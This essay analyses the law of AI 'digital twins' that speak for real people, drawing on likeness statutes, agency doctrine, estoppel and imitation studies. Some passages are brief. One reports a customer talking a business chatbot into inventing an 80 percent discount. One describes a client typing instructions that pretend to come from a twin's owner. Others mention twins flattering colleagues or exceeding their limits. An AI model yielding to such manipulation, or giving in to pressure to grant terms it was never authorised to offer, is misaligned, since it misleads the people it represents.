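The effect of a license's expiry is less clear for a twin than for a film. A replica that is part of a recording, an audiovisual work or a transmission may stay in use after the license ends, in line with the license's terms. This is sensible for a film, since the actor would otherwise have to be cut out of it after ten years. But a provider might argue that a conversational twin is also an existing replica, and keep it producing new sentences after the license ends. The better reading is that each new conversation is a new use, though the text doesn't settle the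 point.

The NO FAKES Act would make people liable for making a replica available to the public if they know, or deliberately avoid knowing, that the right holder didn't authorize it. It has exceptions for news, satire and some documentary uses. Operators would have good reason to keep copies of their licenses. If a website takes down a replica, the person who posted it can dispute the removal but needs a notarized signature to do so, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*.

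None of this is law yet. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously by voice vote on June 18, 2026, according to Donaldson (2026). Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, single-handedly blocked it on the Senate floor on September 30. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

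### A British definition that includes values

The American laws protect how a person looks and sounds. Chi Onwurah, a British member of Parliament, wants to protect how a person thinks as well. *Personal Data (Digital Twin)* describes a bill that she scheduled for September 9, 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a member make a short speech for a new law. Few bills that start this way are enacted.

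She mainly targets online platforms that build models of people from their friends, purchases and viewing habits to predict their behavior and aim advertising at them. The bill would ban creating a digital twin without the person's explicit consent. Her provisional definition covers a digital representation that simulates a human's appearance or "cognitive performance" and has characteristics such as speech, knowledge, personality, values or preferences.

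This goes further than the foreign laws she cites as examples. By her account, the French provisions cover pictures and deepfakes, Tennessee's cover name, photograph, voice and likeness, and Denmark's cover face, voice and body. None of these would cover a twin that only exchanges text messages, but hers would if the twin reasons or chooses like the person it replicates.

The definition may be too wide, though. A streaming service's guess that someone likes Korean thrillers is a representation of their preferences, and lawyers could dispute whether it also simulates "cognitive performance". Onwurah seems to want at least some such profiles included. A final text would have to distinguish a model that predicts what people will watch from one that answers their mail.

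She takes the standard of consent from the UK GDPR, Britain's data protection law, which requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Children under 13 couldn't consent. The bill might exempt educational research and digital twins of the dead.

The proposed ban concerns creating replicas, and a consultant who runs their own twin has already agreed to having it made. If the twin then accepts a job, the ban would not strengthen the client's claim or the consultant's defense.

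### After the person dies

An agent's authority generally ends once the agent learns of the principal's death, but a person's likeness can earn money for decades after death. New York protects a likeness for 40 years after death, and Right of Publicity Roadmap notes that the state's law has a separate provision on replicas of deceased performers. Tennessee's right also passes to heirs.

California's *AB 1836* amended the state's existing statute on deceased personalities. Perkins Coie describes the change as expanding the prohibitions on replicas of their voices and likenesses. The statute defines a "personality" as someone whose likeness had commercial value when they died. That would easily include James Dean, whom a film production cast in 2019, 64 years after his death, but not most consultants.

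NO FAKES would protect everyone's voice and likeness for 10 years after death. Heirs could then renew the right in five-year steps, up to 70 years after death, if they showed recent authorized public use of the voice or likeness. A recording still on sale would be enough, so a singer's family would have little trouble renewing, but an unknown person's family would probably lose the right after the first decade. Heirs' licenses would have to be written, signed, and describe the uses, but the 10-year maximum on a license would apply only while the individual is alive.

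Heirs therefore acquire the power to permit an imitation, but not to make the dead person promise anything new. Suppose the consultant dies and her daughter inherits the rights in her likeness. The daughter keeps the twin running, and it tells a client that the report will be ready by the 30th. The dead woman hasn't made a promise, and her estate doesn't owe a report merely because the voice was hers. But if the daughter is running the twin as a business, the promise may well be the daughter's, since she is now the operator.

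Promises the consultant made while alive are different, because her estate may have to honor them. Her daughter would therefore want to be able to show which recordings in her mother's voice date from before her mother's death.

Consent given in life can also leave unclear who controls a replica after the person dies. In *Beloved Afterlives*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) audited the public documents of 93 systems. Most were memorial services for dead people or pets, and the rest were tools that could supply a voice or personality for such a service. The documents for 82 of the systems gave little information about consent or authority, or about how to object. The researchers didn't open accounts or test the services, so some may have better controls than they advertise. But the public documents are all that a son has to go on if he finds a bot speaking as his late father.

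One case Shi and DiFranzo discuss is synthetic videos of Qiao Renliang, a Chinese celebrity, which strangers made after his death and his family objected to. A likeness right suits that dispute well because the family can act against the strangers. It works less well when relatives disagree. If a parent's will leaves the likeness to one of three children, that child can license a chatbot trained on the parent's letters to all three. Shi and DiFranzo would let other affected people ask for notice, review or the removal of particular material, without giving each of them a veto over the whole replica.

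### Replicas that fall outside the definitions

In *Illusions of Control* (2026), Makena Binker Cosen argues that the law has mostly defined replicas around deception or performers' labor, so it fits poorly with replicas that people make of themselves and often use openly. She had built a digital replica of herself in a matter of days, with amateur knowledge and a small budget. During a talk on deepfakes, she answered a planned phone call and let the replica step in for her.

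The revised NO FAKES Act is intended to protect people from replicas created without their consent, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026). All the American definitions of a digital replica depend on a voice or a visual likeness. An AI twin trained on ten years of someone's email, with no face and only written answers, could therefore bargain exactly as that person does and still not be a "digital replica" in California or New York.

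The part of the objection about covering only performers is weaker, at least against AB 2602. Proskauer's *California enacts generative AI law addressing digital replicas of performers* argues that the law could affect contracts for video games, advertisements and text-to-speech services. The law's wording may extend further, since it refers to an "individual" and to "personal or professional services" and does not mention acting.

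Suppose a consultant at a Los Angeles firm signed an employment contract, without a lawyer or a union, that lets the firm use her "voice and likeness in any firm software". The firm's AI replica of her now takes video calls that she would have taken. She has a decent argument that the clause is unenforceable. The firm would reply that a client call isn't a "performance", or that nobody "fixed" it, though the second reply would be harder to defend if the firm records its calls.

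AB 2602 protects subscribers to a twin service much less, because they aren't agreeing to work for the provider and so the contract isn't for their services. NO FAKES would help more, because its licensing rules don't depend on employment. But its liability rules concern replicas made available to the public, and a replica used in a private call with one client may not qualify.

### What the client can do with these laws

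None of these laws determines whether a twin's promise to a client is binding. They govern the relationship between the represented person and whoever wants to use the replica. If a court refuses to enforce the Los Angeles firm's clause, the firm loses its contractual permission for those performances. A client to whom the twin has already promised a report still has whatever claim against the firm contract law allows. The statutes barely affect consultants who run their own twins, because nobody is using their likeness without permission.

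Defenders of the statutes can argue that these laws were never meant to replace contract and agency law, just as trademark statutes don't decide who must deliver the goods. That seems right to me as a matter of drafting, but it means a business can comply with every likeness law in the country and still not know what its AI replica can commit it to.

The required description could help a little. If the consultant has signed a document stating that the twin "answers questions about published reports and books meetings", that document is written evidence of what she allowed. It would be useful in a dispute with her firm or with a client who had seen it. Against a client who hadn't, it would be much like the art collector's private instruction to his broker.

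### How much people can sign away

The laws can also look too permissive. In California, a performer with a lawyer can agree to the universe clause. In Tennessee, people can assign the right to their likeness outright. Even NO FAKES would allow a ten-year exclusive license, which might stop the consultant from running a twin of herself if it were exclusive enough.

There is a respectable case for letting people do this. Adults sell valuable things all the time, and a studio will pay less for a replica if it can't count on using it for a whole project. AB 2602 was mainly a response to performers who hadn't understood what they were signing, and advice from a competent lawyer is a reasonable way to fix that.

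Oakland Privacy, a group that supported AB 2602, wanted to protect people's physical attributes for a while longer, until everyone better understands what they are selling. A lawyer in 2026 can explain a clause very well and still have little idea what a replica will be able to do in 2036, so legal advice is a less convincing safeguard against future uses. For long licenses, the NO FAKES maximum term seems the better protection, because it doesn't depend on anyone's foresight.

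Binker Cosen doubts that time limits will work in practice for consumer services. Someone who wants to keep using their replica but withdraw permission for wider training may have to accept both or leave. If they leave, the provider may delete the replica but keep other models trained on their recordings. Users can't inspect those models, and to get evidence in court they usually have to survive an early motion to dismiss. A person whose ten-year license has expired could therefore have a good claim against the provider without being able to find out.

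## The view that a replica may speak but never commit its person

The tool view, agency law and the performers' contracts all allow a replica to make binding promises if the right person deployed it or gave permission. A stricter view rules out such promises, so the consultant's twin may explain a report or take a message but may never accept a job, and the consultant can't change that in the settings.

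Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *From Role to Person*, state the rule most plainly. They study "twin agents", which represent a worker's knowledge, perspective and way of communicating to colleagues while the worker is away. They say a twin agent should "never" impersonate its person or commit actions on their behalf. They consider a twin agent that passes for its person a failure, whereas an engineer building a digital twin of a jet engine wants the closest possible copy.

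### Why a colleague might doubt a twin

Andersson and Elmqvist put the ban in their definition of a twin agent and don't defend it separately. Their main argument is about trust, but it also supports the ban. Suppose a twin tells a colleague that the consultant dislikes a new pricing model, which the colleague finds surprising. There are three possible explanations:

- *Schema gap*: the twin's picture of the consultant is incomplete or wrong.
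- *Epistemic gap*: the colleague doesn't know what the consultant thinks, and the twin may be right.
- *Model artifact*: the language model has failed, for example by inventing a fact or by telling the colleague what they want to hear.

The colleague can't tell these apart. People gradually learn the *error boundary* of most software, the conditions under which it fails, because they find out when it was wrong. Andersson and Elmqvist call a twin's error boundary "structurally unlearnable" because colleagues have no independent access to what the absent person thinks.

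That claim is too strong. The colleague can ask the consultant on Monday, and after a few months of asking, they would have a fair idea of when the twin goes wrong. But many colleagues won't ask, partly because doubting someone's twin can feel like doubting the person, a problem that Andersson and Elmqvist also discuss. Their argument comes from conversations they had while designing a simulated workplace, and they plan to test it later.

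Still, if a client can't tell whether a replica's "yes" reflects the consultant's wishes or the model's tendency to agree, the client has weak grounds for treating it as the consultant's promise. Some replicas usually predict their person's answers correctly in tests, but that doesn't solve the problem, because the client can't tell which answers are wrong.

### Handing over the power to act

Milano and Nyholm (2024), in *Advanced AI Assistants That Act on Our Behalf May Not Be Ethically or Legally Feasible*, raise a more basic doubt that applies even to assistants that don't imitate anyone. Google DeepMind had published a report on what kind of AI assistants people want. Milano and Nyholm think it is more fundamental to ask whether such assistants are feasible, given basic ethical and legal requirements. They single out liability and whether users can effectively transfer some of their "agential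 powers" to software.

Agential powers are, roughly, the abilities people use when they act, such as choosing, promising and consenting. People often delegate some of these to each other, so the doubt must be about software in particular. A broker who bids for an art collector understands what a bid is and can answer for a bad one. An opinion essay in Undark (2026) argues that an AI agent can simulate regret but can't truly bear a sanction, repair the damage or ask forgiveness. If the consultant's twin makes a promise that the consultant then breaks, a person will have to answer to the client for it.

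But this shows only that somebody must answer for the promise. Under the tool view, that person is the operator, and the promise isn't forbidden. To justify a ban, supporters of the strict view must also show that the consultant can't fairly answer for a promise made without the consultant's knowledge.

In *Is Meaningful Human Control Over Personalised AI Assistants Possible?*, Kuilman, Nyholm and colleagues (2025) borrow two conditions for meaningful human control from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Tracking* requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people involved. *Tracing* requires someone who understands the system and its social significance, and who can therefore reasonably take responsibility for what it does. That person needn't be in control at the time. A drunk driver, for example, may have lost control of his car, but he is still responsible because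 he chose to drink and then drive.

A consultant is a little like the drunk driver if they knew that the twin sometimes accepted work, but not if their provider had promised that it couldn't.

Kuilman and colleagues expect trade-offs and don't propose a ban. They suggest that people may want checks before an assistant takes high-stakes actions, though this could become a hassle. In one of their examples, an assistant negotiating for its user accepts a job that pays well but offers no chance of advancement. Most people would want to see that contract first, but they might not want to approve a haircut appointment.

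Nyholm doesn't oppose replicas as such either. According to a summary in Tech Policy Press, he and John Danaher proposed five conditions for permissible digital duplicates: consent, some positive value, transparency, efforts to limit harm, and use only in appropriate settings. A twin that openly answers questions could meet all five.

### Jeremy Allaire's twin and AI Mark

Allaire's employees at Circle use his twin much as the strict view recommends. He told The Straits Times that they can consult it before they "bring something to me". An engineer could try a proposal on the twin, hear the objection Allaire would probably raise, and fix the problem before meeting him. Allaire calls it the "Jeremy Allaire skill", and few people would take that name to mean Allaire himself. Allaire still makes the decision, at least if the engineer goes to the meeting.

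An executive at the storage company Wasabi went further in one way, by using a video of his avatar to present at a board meeting. A recorded video is among the safest kinds of replica because it can't agree to anything the board proposes.

Mark Sewards, a Labour MP from Leeds, opened his AI twin to the public in August 2025. Neural Voice, a startup in his constituency, built it for free, according to West Leeds Dispatch's *MP Mark Sewards launches AI version of himself*. Sewards describes the plan in *What ‘AI Mark’ taught me about the realities of the new technology* as a clever voicemail that would answer policy and casework questions while his office was closed. He supplied his speeches, positions and typical solutions to casework questions, and spent about two hours recording his voice.

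Firstpost's *‘UK’s first virtual MP’* (2025) reports that AI Mark could give advice, offer support or forward messages to his team. None of these tasks requires it to commit Sewards to anything. AI Mark also wouldn't give opinions on opposition politicians or the prime minister.

According to The Nightly, callers heard a voice very like Mark Sewards's say, "Hi, I'm AI Mark Sewards, Labour MP for Leeds South West and Morley". The greeting discloses that the speaker is an AI but also introduces it as an MP. In the BBC's *MP becomes first to create himself as an AI bot*, Susan Oman of the University of Sheffield warns that people, especially older people, may not realize they are talking to a bot.

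Sewards found the limits hard to set. AI Mark needed loose limits to hold a useful conversation, but loosening them even slightly made it more likely to write Tinder profiles on demand. After thousands of conversations, he tightened them until it responded only to key phrases, which made it hard to distinguish from an ordinary chatbot. He also read every transcript so that his team wouldn't miss a constituent's question, and AI Mark saved him no time.

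AI Mark ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model even by 2025 standards, and a current model would probably keep to its limits better. But Sewards would still have had to read the transcripts, because constituents would have asked for things only he or his staff could do.

### Acts that the law keeps for the person

The law already applies a version of the strict view to a few acts. A *power of attorney* is a document in which someone authorizes an agent, often a relative, to handle their affairs. The Florida Senate's text of the state's power-of-attorney statute lists acts that an agent may not perform even with written permission. The statute gives no reasons, but they aren't hard to guess:

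- *Voting in a public election.* If agents could vote for other people, a vote buyer or a bullying relative could collect ballots and be sure of the result.
- *Swearing to what the principal personally knows.* A sworn statement is useful because the witness saw the events and faces punishment for lying about them.
- *Making or revoking a will.* By the time anyone disputes a will, the person who could explain it is dead, so courts want proof of intent from that person's own act.
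- *Doing work that a contract requires from the principal personally.* Someone who hires a particular portrait painter is paying for that painter's skill.
- *Acting as a trustee or court-appointed guardian in the principal's place.* Somebody chose the principal for that role because they trusted the principal, not the agent.

The rule on personal work also affects the consultant. If a client hires the consultant for the consultant's own judgment, then by the same reasoning the twin can't write the report, no matter who agreed to it.

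But the list is narrow. Under the same statute, an agent can vote the principal's shares at a company meeting. Even marriage has exceptions. California lets a service member fighting in a war overseas marry through a stand-in, and Montana lets some couples marry with both absent. In California, the soldier has already chosen a spouse and signed a document for the purpose, so the stand-in only has to take part in the ceremony. The stand-in commits the soldier without making any decisions, unlike the consultant's twin, which decided on a price the consultant had never considered.

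Under a *supported decisionmaking agreement*, which Florida added to its law in 2024, an agent can obtain information and communicate on the principal's behalf but cannot bind the principal. This is close to what Andersson and Elmqvist want from a twin. The main difference is that the Florida agent helps convey what the principal has decided, while a twin composes answers its person has never seen.

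### Powers that someone must grant expressly

An agent needs the principal's express permission for some other acts. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model for state laws, these include making gifts, changing a trust, naming a new beneficiary and passing the agent's authority to someone else. A sentence that lets the agent do everything the principal could do isn't enough. The drafters require express permission because these acts put the principal's property and estate plan at risk. For example, an agent who can change the beneficiary of a life insurance policy can undo years of the principal's planning.

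The rule also guards against dishonest agents. According to a note printed with a Maine Legislature bill, the act doesn't require banks and other outsiders to investigate an agent before dealing with them. In exchange, it makes the most dangerous powers harder to grant. Unless the document provides otherwise, an agent who isn't the principal's spouse, ancestor or descendant also can't benefit themselves through a power to make gifts.

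Utah Code's *Authority that requires specific grant* contains the same list. Florida is stricter and requires the principal to sign or initial next to each listed power. There, a general clause letting the agent do whatever the principal can do grants no authority. A court that treated the twin's settings like a Florida power of attorney would give no effect to "deal with clients as I would".

These rules support the strict view less than they seem to. Lawmakers consider some acts too important for an agent to infer permission, but they usually require clearer permission rather than ban the agent from acting. Agreeing to write a report isn't on either list. The Uniform Act even lets an agent with general authority make contracts "on terms agreeable to the agent", within the subjects it covers. A defender of the strict view therefore has to show that software is different from a human agent,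 since the law doesn't treat this type of contract as special.

### When talk commits someone

The strict view also has to distinguish speaking from committing, which is hard to do. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that assertions, promises and orders normally create obligations. If you tell a friend that the bank is open on Sundays, you owe it to them to have a good reason for thinking so. When a chatbot makes the same statement, the friend has nobody suitable to hold accountable.

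Other philosophers assign the responsibility to the chatbot's owner, but Löhr doubts that this works. He concludes that people must either deny that chatbots really speak or broaden the idea of responsibility to include them, and he prefers the second option. But his main example is an assistant that talks in its own name. A twin's listeners at least know whom to complain to, because it talks in the name of a real person with money and a reputation.

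An answer to an employee can also amount to an instruction. Suppose an engineer at Circle asks Allaire's twin whether to delay a launch, and it answers, "I'd delay it." She would hear that as an opinion if a colleague said it, but because it comes from the chief executive's double, she might reasonably take it as an order and skip the meeting about it, especially if the company has never told staff how to treat the twin's answers.

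Prices are just as awkward for this view, because the wording of a quote can turn it into an offer. In *Harvey v Facey* (1893), a buyer telegraphed to ask the lowest price for a property called Bumper Hall Pen. The owner replied that it was £900, and the buyer tried to accept. The Privy Council found no contract, because the owner had only answered a question. A few years later, in *Fairmount Glass Works v. Crunden-Martin Woodenware*, a glassmaker answered a similar question about Mason jars by quoting prices "for immediate acceptance". A Kentucky court held that this was an offer the buyer could accept. A twin trained on the consultant's emails could easily pick up a phrase like that.

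A replica can commit its person even by refusing an offer. *Social Media Clones* (Liu, Shirvani and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 32 social media users about eight imagined uses of AI clones, including Undercover Rejection, which writes messages that turn down invitations. In contract law a rejection usually ends an offer, so if a clone turned down an $8,000 job, the consultant it spoke for could lose work they wanted, even though the clone had promised nothing.

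Liu and colleagues also found that people tend to act more like their clones to avoid awkward mismatches. Their participants mostly discussed hypothetical clones, so this may not hold in daily life. If it does, people will honor much of what their clones say without any law requiring it.

Nor does avoiding promises avoid liability, as Air Canada found when its chatbot gave a careless answer about bereavement fares.

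### Labels and a confirmation step

Defenders of the strict view can reply that people needn't interpret each sentence to tell speech from commitment. The twin can tell people at the start that it can't agree to anything, and its person can confirm each commitment before it counts, perhaps by tapping a button. Circle's engineer would then know that "I'd delay it" isn't an instruction until Allaire confirms it.

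Andersson and Elmqvist consider a general badge insufficient because it doesn't show colleagues whether the twin is relaying something its person wrote or guessing at their view. They would label the two differently. The twin would also cite its source where possible, such as a project brief the person wrote. It would warn colleagues when it goes beyond such material and give them an easy way to raise doubts with the real person.

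Labels for commitments would need to be equally specific. AI Mark told callers in its greeting that it was an AI, but not whether it could promise them anything. The consultant's twin could open with, "I'm an AI and can't accept work or agree to a price, but I'll pass on your offer." A client who heard that could hardly claim later to have believed there was a deal. The warning would also help the consultant under agency law and, in countries that have enacted the United Nations model law, under its Article 8.

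The label works less well if the twin contradicts it. If the twin agrees to $8,000 forty minutes after that greeting, the client might wonder whether the consultant has changed the rules for good customers. A confirmation step avoids this confusion because the client can wait for a message from the consultant.

People may confirm things without reading them, though. Kuilman and colleagues worry that users will accept a bad outcome because they assume their assistant knows better. Still, the consultant would have a chance to notice the $8,000 before owing anyone a report. Making one decision per job is also far less work than reading every transcript, as Sewards did.

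A ban on commitments is harder to justify when the commitments are small. Booking a meeting obliges the consultant to turn up, so a strict ban would stop the twin from booking one without approval. If the consultant has to approve every time slot, the twin saves little work. Most people would probably want exceptions for small commitments, and a ban with exceptions is hard to distinguish from the agency view with narrow permissions.

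### What the consultant should do next

On the strict view, the twin's agreement had no effect, so the consultant owes no report and can't bill $8,000 until they personally accept the job. This would be true even if the consultant had told the twin to deal with clients as they would themselves, or had signed a statement that it could accept jobs worth up to $10,000. The statement would bind the consultant under the agency view, and probably under the performers' standard too.

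No American court has to adopt this view today. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a contract can form even if no person reviewed the software's actions, and the act makes no exception for replicas. The view is therefore better as advice on setting up a replica, or as a proposal to legislators, than as a prediction of how a court would rule.

The client's offer is still open, and the consultant can accept it, ask for $12,000, or decline. The consultant should answer quickly, because the client thinks the report is coming and may be turning other consultants away.

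## Whether looking and sounding like a person creates authority

The client believes there is a deal because an AI twin with the consultant's face and voice agreed to one. On the tool view, the resemblance hardly matters, since the consultant would be just as responsible for a chatbot with a cartoon face. On the strict view, the resemblance can't help the client. Under agency law, it might help if it gives the twin apparent authority.

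The client would need to have reasonably believed that the twin could act for the consultant, because of something the consultant said or did to suggest it. The Restatement calls such words or conduct a *manifestation*. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives much the same account of *ostensible authority*, the usual term in England and Australia.

### What the represented person did

Giving someone a job can be a manifestation. DeMott's *The Contours and Composition of Agency Doctrine* describes a grocery store example that the drafters of the first Restatement argued about in 1928. The owner puts a manager in charge but forbids him to buy sugar, and the manager orders some anyway. The drafters disagreed about whether the owner had to pay the supplier. The owner is easier to hold liable under the current Restatement, because placing someone in a position that people associate with certain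 powers counts as a manifestation, and grocery managers usually buy sugar.

A consultant who sends a twin to a client call has also put it in a position, but it isn't clear what powers go with that position. People know roughly what a grocery manager does. They have no such expectations of twins, because twins do different jobs. Jeremy Allaire's twin comments on proposals, while AI Mark mostly took messages.

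An AI replica's resemblance to a person is weak evidence that the person did anything. *Email address domain name alone not sufficient to cloak agent* (Gelman, 2006) reports a case in which Albert Arillotta arranged a deal with CSX, which was selling old railcars. CSX sued Recovery Express, whose domain name appeared in his email address. A federal court in Massachusetts held that the address alone didn't give him apparent authority. A company can at least control who gets an email account, but a stranger can clone a voice from a few seconds of speech.

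This is why a forgery normally creates no authority. Suppose a fraudster clones the consultant, joins a call and accepts a job to collect a deposit. The client may reasonably believe the clone, but the consultant did nothing to cause that belief.

Vinson & Elkins' *Who's to Blame?* describes a case in Texas federal court in which a buyer, Benchellal, wired payment for goods to fraudsters' bank account instead of to the seller, Okonite. Benchellal argued that the fraudsters had apparent authority to accept payment for Okonite. The court rejected the argument because Okonite had done nothing to create the appearance of authority.

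The law firm Jones Walker describes an employee who transferred about $25 million after a call in which every other apparent participant was synthetic. The quality of such a fake does not make the people it imitates responsible for it.

Carelessness can also affect who bears the loss. In the Sixth Circuit's *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker got into the email account of a car dealer's sales manager. A second dealer, which was buying twenty Ford Explorers from the first for about $736,000, followed the hacker's emailed instructions to wire the money to an out-of-state bank. McDonald Hopkins' *Businesses beware* says that most courts put such a loss on whoever was best placed to prevent the fraud, and ask whether either side ignored warning signs. But according to the law firm Reminger, an Ohio appeals court called the rule's adoption there "not a foregone conclusion".

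These cases are about lost payments on sales that both sides wanted, so they don't show that forged words can create a contract. They would be more relevant if a stranger hijacked the consultant's real AI twin because it had a weak password. Appearing on a podcast shouldn't count as carelessness, because then anyone with public recordings of their voice would risk liability for a forgery.

### Whether the client sees one person or two

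If the consultant did deploy the twin, the argument is about what the client believed. DeMott suggests in a 2026 article that apparent authority could supply "anchor points for liability" when people hold out a tool in their dealings with others. This approach is attractive because clients can't inspect a twin's settings.

Mik disagrees, because a counterparty can believe that an agent has authority only if they perceive two entities, an agent and a principal. If Amazon deployed a shopping bot, she doubts that anyone would distinguish the bot from Amazon. She notes that the tribunal in the Air Canada case treated the chatbot as part of the website. She adds that the doctrine would be even harder to apply if the software worked invisibly in the background or dealt only with another AI agent.

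Her Amazon example is debatable, because shoppers can tell a clerk from a store, and many could probably tell a bot from the company that runs it. But her objection is much stronger against an unlabeled twin. The client on the video call thinks she is talking to the consultant, so she has no belief about anyone's authority to act for the consultant. The Australian law firm Thomson Geer says third parties may reasonably assume that an AI agent is a real person with authority. When the agent is a twin, the client may assume that it is its owner, who needs no authority, and a more convincing twin makes that assumption more likely.

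Agency law barely addresses the case of a client who deals with an unlabeled AI replica and so knows who the principal is but not that an agent is acting. A table in OpenCasebook's *Undisclosed Principal* (2025) sorts deals by whether the counterparty knows the principal's identity and whether she knows that an agent is acting, and it marks this combination "Not possible".

The nearest existing rule covers undisclosed principals. In another version of the grocery example, the manager runs the store in his own name, so suppliers don't know somebody else owns it. He ignores the ban on sugar, buys some on credit and doesn't pay. DeMott reports that all the advisers who answered thought the owner should pay. The American Law Institute now states in section 2.06 that an undisclosed principal can't rely on private instructions that give the agent less authority than a third party would have expected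 had she known about the principal.

The rule exists because the owner set up the arrangement that misled the supplier, just as the consultant set up the one that misled the client. But applied to a twin, the test could leave a client who was deceived in no better position than one who was told about the twin. The outcome would depend on what the client would have expected if she had known a twin was on the call, and she might well have expected it to take a message.

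Mik's objection is much weaker when an employer runs the twin. Suppose a consulting firm sends an unlabeled twin of an employee to the call. The client thinks the employee can take on work because the firm gave the employee that role. Her only mistake is thinking the employee is there in person. If courts accept DeMott's idea of holding out a tool, apparent authority would fit this case quite well and would bind the firm, not the employee.

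### Estoppel and direct attribution

For the self-employed consultant, *estoppel* is a better fit. It stops people from denying an appearance that they were responsible for. Section 2.05 of the Restatement applies when someone makes a "detrimental change in position" because she justifiably believes that a transaction is on a particular person's account. That person can be liable in either of two situations:

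- They caused the belief intentionally or carelessly.
- They knew of the belief, and that it might lead others to act, but didn't take reasonable steps to correct it.

OpenCasebook's *Estoppel* describes the doctrine as similar to apparent authority. The difference helps the client here, because the section's wording requires her to believe only that the deal is the consultant's, not that an agent was acting. An unlabeled twin on a video call will almost always produce that belief, and the consultant could have prevented it with a one-sentence disclosure.

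The client must also have acted on the belief in a way that hurts her. She has a good argument if she turned away another consultant, but probably not if the consultant calls an hour later to explain and she has done nothing in the meantime.

Estoppel can also apply to some forgeries. Suppose the consultant learns that a fake is contacting clients and could easily warn them, but says nothing because the publicity would be embarrassing. A client who then relies on the fake could argue that the consultant's silence is enough for estoppel.

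The other route is direct attribution, which treats the twin's words as the consultant's own. It requires no belief about an agent, so Mik's objection doesn't arise. Hoffman (2026) defends the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act's treatment of electronic agents as a practical way to determine which human is "on the hook" for an automated transaction.

Resemblance plays no part in this route either. The twin's words count as the consultant's because the consultant ran the twin, just as a forged clone's words count as the forger's. The face and voice affect only how the client could reasonably understand those words. A client who thinks she is dealing with the consultant in person has no reason to wonder about a spending limit or a missing permission, so agreement to $8,000 seems ordinary. On these routes, the consultant's private limits are therefore least useful when the twin is not labeled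 as an AI.

### What a label changes

A label can help or hurt the client, depending on its content. If the twin opens with "I'm the consultant's AI twin", the client knows that there are two entities, so Mik's objection no longer applies and she can argue apparent authority. She must still show why she thought this twin could accept work. An email from the consultant telling her to settle terms with the twin would be enough, but the twin's face would not.

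If the twin adds that it can't accept work or agree to a price, the person dealing with it has notice of the limit and can't reasonably believe it has that authority. DeMott criticizes *Menard v. Dage-MTI*, an Indiana decision from 2000 that reached the opposite result for a human agent. The court held a company to a deal its president had made, although the other side knew from earlier dealings that the president needed the board's approval. The decision rested on inherent agency power, a doctrine the current Restatement has dropped. Under that doctrine, the company would have had to keep reminding people of a limit they already knew about.

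Labels that claim authority are harder to judge because the client can't tell who wrote them. A human agent can't create authority by announcing it. But if the consultant wrote the twin's greeting, "I can accept jobs up to $10,000" is the consultant's own statement. If the model made the sentence up, it is closer to the salesman's homemade Acme brochure. The client would be sensible to assume that the greeting came from the consultant.

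Hinojosa argues in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that businesses shouldn't escape their chatbots' promises through boilerplate disclaimers, because customers can't check a promise when they rely on it and the business chose to present the bot as an official channel. This is a good argument against a disclaimer buried in the terms of service, but it is less persuasive against a specific limit that the customer has just heard out loud, at least until the replica contradicts that limit.

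### Talking a twin into a deal

Hinojosa's main example is a small British business whose owner asked for legal advice on Reddit in February 2026. A customer had reportedly spent an hour persuading the company's chatbot to invent a discount and keep raising it. When the discount reached 80 percent, the chatbot generated a coupon code. The ordering system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds and put the code in the order's comments. The business canceled the order and refunded the deposit.

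The business had deployed the chatbot as an official channel, so the customer could point to that as a manifestation of the chatbot's authority. It is harder to show that the customer's belief in that authority was reasonable. Someone who has spent an hour extracting an 80 percent discount has good reason to suspect that the business never meant to offer it, and the system's refusal of the code was another hint.

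Clients often bargain hard with human consultants, though, and that isn't manipulation. A better test is what led the client to believe the twin had authority. If she tells the twin that the consultant has already approved the price, or types instructions that pretend to come from its owner, she has created any appearance of authority herself. The client who offered $8,000 did nothing like that, since she made only one offer and the twin answered it.

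The cases in between will be hard because a twin may give in to pressure that its owner would resist. A client who gets a discount from a consultant's twin after asking four times may think she has persuaded the consultant, when she has only found a weakness in the software.

### The Personal Imitation Game

Estoppel and apparent authority both depend partly on whether it is reasonable to mistake a twin for its owner. Researchers at the University of Illinois tested something close to this in *Who are you?*, using a Personal Imitation Game. An interrogator chats by text with two people under aliases: the *target*, whom the interrogator knows, and an impersonator pretending to be the target. After at most ten minutes, the interrogator has to pick the real one.

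The researchers first ran 30 rounds with humans only, in groups who knew each other well. Interrogators picked correctly in 17.

They then built a system to imitate the paper's lead author. It drew on 434,085 messages sent and received on six platforms between 2013 and 2024, as well as a personality test, a profile of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. For each reply, the software retrieved the 50 most relevant pieces of the archive and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that is now well out of date. It also paused and typed at human speed.

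Twenty of the author's friends played without knowing that an AI was involved. In 10 rounds, the system took the author's place while one friend imitated him and another judged. The judges chose the system over the friend in 7 of those rounds. In another 20 rounds, the system competed against the author, and the friends chose the author in 13.

Neither result differs reliably from chance. If the judges had guessed at random, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 would have occurred about a third of the time (p = 0.34), and one at least as uneven as 13 to 7 about a quarter of the time (p = 0.26). Passing the usual 5 percent test would have required 9 out of 10, or 15 out of 20. The results therefore don't show that the system imitates the author better than his friends do, or that it is less convincing than the author himself. They don't show that the system is indistinguishable from him either,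 since the true rate of picking the author could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 82 percent.

The author was also at a disadvantage in the direct contest because he answered two chats at once while each copy of the system handled one.

The number of friends who suspected an AI is simpler and more useful for the client's case. When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected it, though the question itself may have prompted some of them. The other 14 had known the author for years and were looking for an impostor, yet reported no suspicion. A client on an ordinary call isn't looking for one and usually knows the consultant less well. The paper cites a related study in which current methods failed against acquaintances but did far better against strangers.

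This suggests that someone can mistake a twin for its owner in a text chat without being careless, but the experiment had only one target, all the friends were men, and nobody saw a face or heard a voice. The players also discussed problems such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, so nobody had to decide whether a promise was binding.

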